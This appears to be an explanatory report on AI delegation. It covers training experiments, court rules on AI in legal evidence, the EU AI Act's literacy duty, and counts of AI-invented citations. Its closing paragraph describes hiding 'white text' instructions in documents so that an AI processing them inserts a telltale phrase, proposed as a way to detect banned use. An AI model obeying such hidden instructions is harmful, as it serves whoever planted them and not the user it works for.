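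Engeler and Gilbert describe earlier experiments in which Gilbert and colleagues (2020) found that people use too many reminders, partly because they underestimate their own memory. This bias disappeared when the researchers told people which option would probably earn them more, but it persisted when they manipulated people's confidence. Easy practice rounds with positive feedback made one group overconfident, and hard rounds with negative feedback made another underconfident. The more confident group set fewer reminders, but both groups still set too many. Separately, Sachdeva and Gilbert found that paying people according to their points reduced the bias without eliminating it.

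Advice worked, but it replaced people's own judgement. Engeler and Gilbert tried to improve that judgement by having 116 online participants do nine practice rounds. Half of them predicted their accuracy before each round and afterwards learned whether they had guessed too high or too low. The training corrected their beliefs about their memory, which they underestimated by less than 1 percentage point on average, compared with almost 15 percentage points in the control group. But their choices were no better. Their bias towards reminders was 1.64 points, compared with 1.16 in the control group.

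For several years, this looked like good evidence that people can know their own abilities and still choose badly. Then Ngai and Gilbert (2026) tested the training again with 164 people in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. They cut the training to five rounds, paid a £1 bonus to everyone who scored in the top half, and revised the task to measure choices more precisely. This time the training worked, and people who received it had a bias of 0.81 points, compared with 1.60 for those who did not.

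A second experiment, with 416 people, replicated the result and separated the effects of each part of the training. Making predictions improved people's choices only when they also found out how accurate those predictions had been.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because a modest benefit would fit both. The 2020 data are consistent with training reducing the bias by up to about half a point, and the first 2026 experiment is consistent with a reduction as small as a tenth of a point. The bonus may also have mattered, since participants in 2020 earned a flat fee and had no financial reason to make an effort to remember. Ngai and Gilbert changed the payment and the measurement together, so it's unclear which change revealed the effect.

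Their success also doesn't show that people learned to tell one task from another. Every round was about equally hard, and only the number of points on offer varied. The training helped people set a better threshold for using reminders, but they weren't tested on whether they could pick out the particular circles they would forget. Most people set too many reminders to begin with, so anything that made everyone set fewer would have raised the average score. Some evidence suggests that the training did more than this. The average distance from the best threshold, counting errors in both directions, fell from 2.30 points to 1.91, although the drop was only just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.048).

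### Four explanations

Lessons about AI could fail for at least four reasons. The table shows how each explanation fares against the evidence.

| Explanation | Consultants | Pupils | Reminder experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesson taught facts, not choices | Fits badly, as the lesson warned them about this kind of problem | Fits, but untested | Advice about the choice itself worked |
| It made people overconfident in using the tool | Possible, but a guess | No sign of it | Not tested |
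| It changed overall reliance without improving discrimination | Fits, if the gap between the AI groups is real | Fits, but the sample is small | Not tested |
| It gave no practice with feedback | Plausible | Plausible | Supported by one study of two |

The Estonian text may have failed because it spent little time on deciding when to trust ChatGPT. It mostly covered how ChatGPT works and how it can go wrong, along with a few ways to check an answer, such as asking for the reasoning and looking up facts elsewhere. Only a comparison with a lesson that concentrated on deciding when to trust ChatGPT could confirm this explanation. The consultants' lesson is harder to explain this way, because it came close to telling them what to do. They heard that they should not lean on GPT-4 for this sort of problem, and within the hour most of them used it on one anyway. People can know a rule and not follow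 it, as happened in the course by Mozannar and colleagues, and people also break professional rules about AI.

The reminder experiments show that advice can work when it concerns the exact choice someone faces. But the researchers in those experiments could calculate the better option. Nobody could have done that for the consultants without already knowing that GPT-4 would get the Kleding case wrong.

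Candelon and colleagues conjecture that the lesson made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4, but they give no measure of confidence to support this. Consultants who took the lesson finished about five minutes sooner than those who had GPT-4 alone, which could reflect either overconfidence or faster prompt writing. Simply trying the tool during the lesson could also have contributed, since Yu and colleagues found that using AI made people more likely to use it again.

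The Estonian results do not support this explanation. Pupils who read the full lesson felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT, but they were no more confident in their answers, and they used its advice less. Confidence may also influence behavior less than it seems to. Ngai and Gilbert describe an experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues in which false feedback changed people's confidence in their memory but not how much they relied on an outside aid.

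The lesson may have made consultants rely on GPT-4 more whatever the task, which would explain the results on both the shoe tasks and the Kleding case. On the shoe tasks, where relying on GPT-4 was right, the lesson improved the quality of the work by a small but statistically significant amount, from 5.68 to 5.86 out of 10. On the Kleding case, where relying on it was a mistake, consultants who took the lesson did worse. In the 2023 working paper of the same name, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues also measured how much of GPT-4's wording survived in the answers about the shoe, and found that consultants who had taken the lesson kept more of it. The researchers note that these consultants may have trusted GPT-4 more, or may have written better prompts and received text that needed less editing. The measurement does not cover the Kleding case, so there is no direct evidence that the lesson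 made people copy more there.

The Estonian pupils seem to have shifted the other way, adopting less of ChatGPT's advice whether it was right or wrong. Puppart and Aru doubt that the pupils had become generally distrustful, because the drop in their adoption of wrong advice was not statistically significant. That argument is weak with only 36 pupils, and the data are compatible with equal drops for wrong and correct advice.

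Puppart and Aru also found that pupils who took longer to decide adopted less wrong advice (a correlation of −0.41) but ignored more correct advice (0.35). They take the first result as a sign that hasty thinking causes over-reliance, but slower pupils may simply have rejected advice more often, whether or not it was correct.

This explanation accounts for the most evidence, including the lesson by Pinski and colleagues, after which people delegated more photos but showed no sign of choosing better which ones to delegate. If BCG had tested only the shoe tasks, it would have concluded that half an hour of training makes consultants better at using AI.

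**Some interventions may have failed because people did not practice with feedback.** Only Ngai and Gilbert tested this directly, by randomly varying whether people learned how accurate their predictions had been. The Estonian pupils had no practice. The consultants did practice with GPT-4, but Candelon and colleagues mention no feedback on whether its answers were right. If GPT-4 did well on the practice case, or seemed to, the consultants could have learned to trust it on the next one. By contrast, pupils in the more successful workshop that Clerc and colleagues studied predicted whether a prompt would work and then tried it.

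Feedback does not always help, though. It did not change people's choices in Engeler and Gilbert's experiment, and it made almost no difference to people labelling photos in the study by Fügener and colleagues. Where it did work, people repeated one short task and learned only about their own memory. A consultant would need to see many business cases, with the right answers, to learn as much about GPT-4, and each case takes half an hour or more. We don't know whether feedback would have made either lesson work.

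A fifth, simpler possible explanation is that people understood the lesson but did not want to do the extra work. Engeler and Gilbert suspect that a wish to avoid mental effort kept their participants using reminders. The Estonian pupils had little reason to make an effort, since their only reward was a lottery for five €20 gift cards, which they could win regardless of their score. The consultants, however, had bonuses and their supervisors' good opinion at stake, and a large share still recommended the wrong brand.

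## What does professional guidance rule out, and do people follow it?

Most professional guidance on AI is about checking its answers, and little of it identifies tasks people must do themselves. The clearest bans concern evidence in court, where it matters more that the words are the witness's own than that they are well written. There is little good evidence on whether people follow the guidance. The best-known figures count court cases involving invented citations, which show that some lawyers don't check AI output but not whether lawyers keep the right tasks for themselves.

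Rules have an advantage over the lessons that failed to help consultants and pupils, because someone following a rule doesn't have to predict whether the AI will make a mistake. This works only if the rule names the task. For example, a lawyer who may not use AI to write a witness statement only needs to notice that she is writing one.

### What judges and lawyers must do themselves

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) gives judges in England and Wales examples of potentially useful tasks for AI, such as summarizing long texts, suggesting topics for a presentation, writing emails and transcribing meetings. It lists only legal research and legal analysis as "not recommended."

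The judiciary gives a different reason for each. It says AI is a poor way to find "new information you cannot verify independently," but may be useful for reminding judges of material they would recognize as correct. To apply this, a judge has to know how well she knows the relevant law, which is a form of metaknowledge. One developer interviewed by Bastos and Ribeiro had adopted much the same rule for code. The judiciary advises against using AI for legal analysis because current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning." That assessment dates from October 2025 and may not hold for better models.

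Two firmer rules also limit what judges can delegate. They must not enter anything that isn't already public into a public chatbot, and they must always read the underlying documents. The second rule greatly reduces the time an AI summary can save. Suppose a judge needs three hours to read a bundle of documents and another 40 minutes to summarize it. An AI summary that takes 10 minutes to request and check saves her half an hour. If she could skip the reading, it would save her three and a half hours.

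Much of the remaining advice is about output that AI has already produced. Judges must check any information from an AI before relying on it and bear in mind that it may be biased. The guidance also lists signs that someone else has used AI, including American spelling and unfamiliar citations.

American lawyers get less help with choosing tasks. The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI (GAI) in 2024. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes the opinion's requirement that managers "establish clear policies regarding the law firm's permissible use" of such tools. Under the opinion, the amount of checking a lawyer must do "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task." Each firm therefore has to decide which tasks to allow. It knows its own staff and clients, but it faces all the difficulties of writing an answer key.

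The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, went much further. Its practice note, in force since February 2025, forbids using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references, which must reflect "a person's own knowledge, not AI-generated content." It also forbids using AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence, and each statement must disclose that AI did not generate its content. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted the same rules, and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* followed in January 2026.

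The note also lists tasks that people may give to AI, including chronologies, witness lists, document summaries and written arguments. Anyone who uses AI for a written argument must check, without relying on AI alone, that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant.

Chief Justice Andrew Bell defended the ban before it took effect. According to *‘Not a substitute’: Chief Justice responds to criticisms of GenAI ban* (Neilson, 2024), Bell wanted to keep inaccuracies and "laziness" out of the profession, and the ban covers even systems that firms have built for themselves. A more accurate AI would resolve the concern about inaccuracies but not the one about laziness, and evidence written with it would still not be in the witness's own words.

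New South Wales also requires expert witnesses to justify some delegation decisions in advance. They may not use AI to draft any part of a report without the court's permission. Applicants must name the program, describe how they will use it, list the documents they want to give it, and state "the benefit to be derived" from using it. An expert who can't identify a benefit has a good reason to write the report without AI. Such an application is worthwhile for a report that may decide a lawsuit, but would be excessive for an email.

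The ban may not last in this form. In November 2025, Bell's *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (2025) invited lawyers to comment on the practice note. The Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* still listed the note in May 2026. That same month, the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026), in the neighboring state, issued a more permissive note that lets people use AI to prepare court documents if they comply with its conditions. Lawyers in both states can buy the same AI systems, so the difference reflects what each court wants to protect and how much risk it will accept.

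England and Wales may soon restrict AI in evidence too. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, published its final recommendations in October 2026. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that lawyers would not have to declare using AI for ordinary legal arguments, because they are already professionally responsible for them. Witnesses describing what they saw or did would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement. Expert witnesses would have to disclose enough about their use of AI for the other side to test the evidence.

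One of the leaders of that work, the High Court judge Joanna Smith, has told experts to start disclosing their use of AI now. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) quotes her view that the key risk is "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent." Smith also advised experts to find out, as soon as they receive instructions, whether data protection, intellectual property or other rules prevent them from using AI.

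The table compares the main documents.

| Guidance | Form | Main reasons | What people must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary | Two discouraged tasks and a duty to check | Answers are hard to verify, analysis is weak, information may leak | Reading the evidence |
| American Bar Association | A duty to check and to set a firm policy | Professional responsibility | Whatever the firm decides |
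| New South Wales practice note | Forbidden tasks, permission for experts and a duty to check | Evidence must be the witness's own | The content of witness evidence |
| Civil Justice Council (proposed) | A declaration | Evidence must be in the witness's own words | The substance of a witness's account |

None of these documents lists speed as a reason to do a task by hand. They exist to protect courts and clients, and a lawyer who wastes ten minutes on a chatbot harms neither. They also contain little about the need to practice skills, although that need seems to lie behind the worry about laziness. Schools and universities have more reason to protect practice. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that Berkeley Law is among the law schools that now bar AI for most coursework. Under such a rule, students don't have to decide for each assignment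 which skills they still need to practice.

Guidance that treats delegation as a skill takes the opposite approach. Dakan and Feller's framework, for instance, can apply to any job, but a person asking whether to use AI still needs a way to decide.

### A witness statement under two sets of rules

Suppose a lawyer has recorded an interview with a warehouse worker who saw a forklift hit a colleague, and wants AI to help turn the recording into a statement for a civil trial. The next table shows how the rules in New South Wales and the Civil Justice Council's proposal would apply to each step. The proposal is not yet a rule, so the last column is an interpretation of its wording.

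| Step | New South Wales | Civil Justice Council's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the recording | Allowed | Probably fine if the transcript is faithful |
| Make a chronology from other documents | Allowed | Unclear if the witness reads it first |
| Suggest questions for a second interview | Probably allowed, as preparation | Unclear |
| Draft the statement from the transcript | Forbidden | Witness could not sign the declaration |
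| Make the witness's wording clearer | Forbidden | Witness probably could not sign |
| Correct the spelling | Allowed | Probably fine |

A duty to check would not have stopped the lawyer at any of these steps. She could let AI draft the statement, compare every sentence with the recording, and correct whatever didn't match. Even if the result were completely accurate, it would still break the rule in New South Wales, because the court objects to her delegating the draft to AI, not just to errors in it.

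The steps marked "unclear" carry a subtler risk that the AI could change the evidence without writing any of it. If an AI suggests asking whether the driver was looking at a phone, the worker may start to remember a phone. In *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*, Local Government Lawyer reports fears that AI tools may "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence." The word "influenced" in the proposed declaration could cover such a suggestion, whereas New South Wales allows AI for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting.

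The broader wording is harder to follow. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are unsure what counts as influence, since even routine preparation and research might qualify. A cautious lawyer might stop using AI for chronologies, which would be under-reliance if that use did no harm, while a less cautious one might decide that almost nothing counts as influence. The New South Wales rule misses some harmful uses, but lawyers can usually tell whether they are following it. The Council could keep its broader aim and make the wording easier to follow by publishing worked examples of each step.

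Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), which summarizes the *Guardian*'s account, describes a recent criminal case in England involving the kind of drafting that both sets of rules are meant to prevent. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked it to write a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected someone. The officer wanted the highest possible sentence and "the most tear-jerking" statement. The Court of Appeal let the offender's four-year sentence stand, but the judges said police officers should never prepare a witness statement this way. The officer lost their frontline role.

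So describes a family court case in which an independent social worker, acting as an expert, used Copilot to help produce assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for a child. The judge could not give the evidence much weight after finding that AI had influenced a significant part of the report.

### What employers in the European Union must teach

In the European Union, the AI rule most likely to affect most workers on the job concerns training. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers companies that develop AI systems and organizations that use them. It originally required them to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy." The EU weakened this requirement in 2026 with an amending law, whose final text matches the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *The Digital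 Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a July summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the literacy duty as relaxed but still mandatory.

The new text requires employers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff," as quoted in *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The measures must account for what staff already know, how the organization will use the AI, and the people it will affect. Employers do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

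Article 4 doesn't explicitly require employers to teach people when not to use AI. The strongest argument that it requires this indirectly comes from the Act's definition of AI literacy, which includes the skills and knowledge "to make an informed deployment of AI systems." Someone who can't recognize an unsuitable task is hardly making an informed choice to use AI on it. The definition also covers awareness of risks and possible harm, so a hospital that taught staff to use a chatbot but never mentioned patient confidentiality would struggle to show it had met the duty.

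But the definition doesn't separate deciding whether to delegate a task from deciding whether to adopt AI. An employer could reasonably read "informed deployment" as knowing how a system works and checking what it produces. The regulator lets each organization decide what its training covers. Its optional outline starts with the basics and history of AI, then moves to technical details, opportunities, risks and legal classification, and ends with training for particular roles. An employer could use the last stage to teach staff which tasks to do themselves, but the regulator doesn't ask for this in the outline.

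The regulator recommends that employers keep records of their training and regularly assess whether it has met its goals. Attendance records would be easy to produce but would not show that anyone made better choices about what to delegate to AI. For instance, the lesson by Pinski and colleagues would fit the first stage of the outline well, but there is no clear sign that it improved anyone's choices.

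Article 4 could still become more specific in practice. The European Commission must publish examples of how to comply, and the board of national authorities that oversees the Act must recommend common objectives. Either could include an exercise in which staff sort their own tasks into those they may delegate and those they must keep. But the law does not require regulators to address which tasks staff should keep, or employers to teach it if they have taken other suitable measures.

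### What the counts of invented citations leave out

The most extensive record of AI misuse in any profession is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It lists decisions in which a court discussed AI and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used.

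Charlotin's list has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. It had 1,398 cases by early May 2026, and Vaquill counted 2,184 in October. That is about five additions a day both before and after early May, although some were probably older decisions that took time to come to light.

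Entries involving American lawyers have grown faster. Vaquill found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 465, or 2.25 times the previous year's number. It's tempting to conclude that the American Bar Association's guidance failed, but the figures can't establish this. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

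recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share containing invented material × share of those that courts catch and discuss

The database can gain more cases each year even if a new rule halves the share of filings with invented citations. Suppose lawyers prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 2% contain an invented citation, and courts catch 20% of those. The database gains 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 40 cases. A new rule then persuades lawyers to check more carefully, and the share falls to 1%. But lawyers also start using AI on 30,000 filings, and judges, who now know what to look for, catch 40% of the bad ones. The database then gains 30,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 120 cases, three times as many as before.

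AI use has risen. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase of a fifth is far too small to explain the growth in cases by itself. But the survey measured whether people used AI, not how often, and someone who used it for one memo last year may use it for every filing now. Detection has probably improved too, since judges, opposing lawyers and journalists are looking for invented citations. Nobody has measured either change well enough to calculate how the error rate has changed.

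A falling count would be just as hard to interpret. If AI systems stopped inventing citations, new cases would stop appearing even if every lawyer stopped checking. Lawyers could also hide fake citations. Vaquill describes an Oregon case in which someone deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they had supposedly supported, which the court called a coverup.

Many people in the database were never subject to lawyers' professional guidance. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involved only people representing themselves, who may have had no other source of advice. Those entries are hardly evidence that guidance for lawyers failed. Some other entries involve people who are supposed to catch such mistakes. Charlotin lists a Quebec case in which a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

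The total also varies by source. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100, but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, analyzed American lawyers' cases and warned that its sample was incomplete and had gone out of date almost immediately.

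Even a perfect count of invented citations would mostly measure the adoption decision. A lawyer who files an invented case didn't check the AI's answer properly, whether or not it was sensible to ask. A lawyer who asks AI about an unfamiliar area of law, then spends all afternoon checking and correcting the answer, has probably delegated badly but won't appear in the database. Most lawyers who break the New South Wales ban won't appear either, because a witness statement rewritten by AI usually contains no citations, and a judge may not notice that AI was used.

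The records are more useful for deciding what a rule should cover. A firm that banned only ChatGPT would leave out legal products that also make errors. Of the 117 American lawyer entries that name a tool, roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, according to Vaquill. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research that put the error rates of leading legal research systems at 17% to 33%, even though these systems look up real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better. New South Wales covers both kinds of tool by naming specialist legal products alongside ordinary chatbots in its definition of generative AI.

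Penalties give lawyers only a weak reason to change what they delegate. Among the 158 entries for American lawyers with a meaningful dollar figure, the median penalty was $3,000. If courts imposed that penalty on one in 50 lawyers who file AI's work unchecked, the average cost would be $60 per filing, less than many lawyers charge for fifteen minutes. Embarrassment and the risk of suspension may matter much more, and one federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months. But the courts Vaquill quotes reduced or increased penalties largely according to whether lawyers admitted the problem, which encourages honesty after a mistake more than it discourages the decision that led to it.

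### How to find out whether a rule works

For a fair test, researchers could take a random sample of filings from a court's records, including those nobody has complained about, and look up every citation. Free Law Project, where Hicks writes, builds free tools for checking AI's work against court records, and Charlotin has developed an automated citation checker, so software could do much of this. The test would produce a rate of false citations that wouldn't rise just because judges had become more suspicious.

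The researchers would then need a comparison. The Local Court of New South Wales adopted its rules almost a year after the higher courts did, which creates an opportunity. Suppose 4 in every 1,000 filings there contained an invented citation before January 2026 and 5 did afterwards. On its own, that looks like failure. But if the rate in a similar court with no new rule rose from 4 to 9 over the same months, the rule may have prevented a larger increase:

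effect = (5 − 4) − (9 − 4) = −4 per 1,000 filings

This assumes that the two courts would otherwise have changed in the same way, which researchers could partly test by comparing the courts' trends in earlier years. Because invented citations are rare, the study would need about 10,700 filings from each court in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

A randomized trial would give a clearer answer. Whenever lawyers at a large firm opened the AI tool, the firm could show half of them a short list of tasks not to delegate and the other half only a reminder to check the answer. It could then compare what each group delegated and whether the list led lawyers to give up useful help with permitted tasks.

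Bans that leave no trace in the finished document need a different method. Lawyers may not admit to breaking a court's rules in an ordinary survey, but a survey can protect them by making individual answers uninformative. Each lawyer privately rolls a die before answering whether they have used AI to write a witness statement. Those who roll a 1 answer yes, those who roll a 6 answer no, and everyone else tells the truth. No one reading the answers can tell whether a particular yes is a confession. Across the whole group, though,

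share answering yes = 1/6 + 2/3 × true share.

If 30% answer yes, the true share is (0.30 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or about 20%. With 1,000 lawyers, the margin of error would be about ±4 percentage points, compared with ±2.5 in an ordinary survey with truthful answers. Repeating the survey before and after a ban would show whether the forbidden use had fallen, if lawyers trusted the die enough to answer honestly.

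Organizations that send out confidential documents could instead use hidden text to detect when people give those documents to AI. The guidance for English judges warns about "white text," instructions hidden in a document that a computer can read but a person can't see. A journal that forbids reviewers to use AI could hide an instruction in each manuscript asking for an unusual phrase in the review, then calculate the share of reviewers whose reviews contain it. That share would be a minimum, because some AI systems would ignore the instruction and some reviewers would delete the phrase. This method would also miss anyone who described the manuscript to a chatbot in their own words, which may breach confidentiality just as badly.
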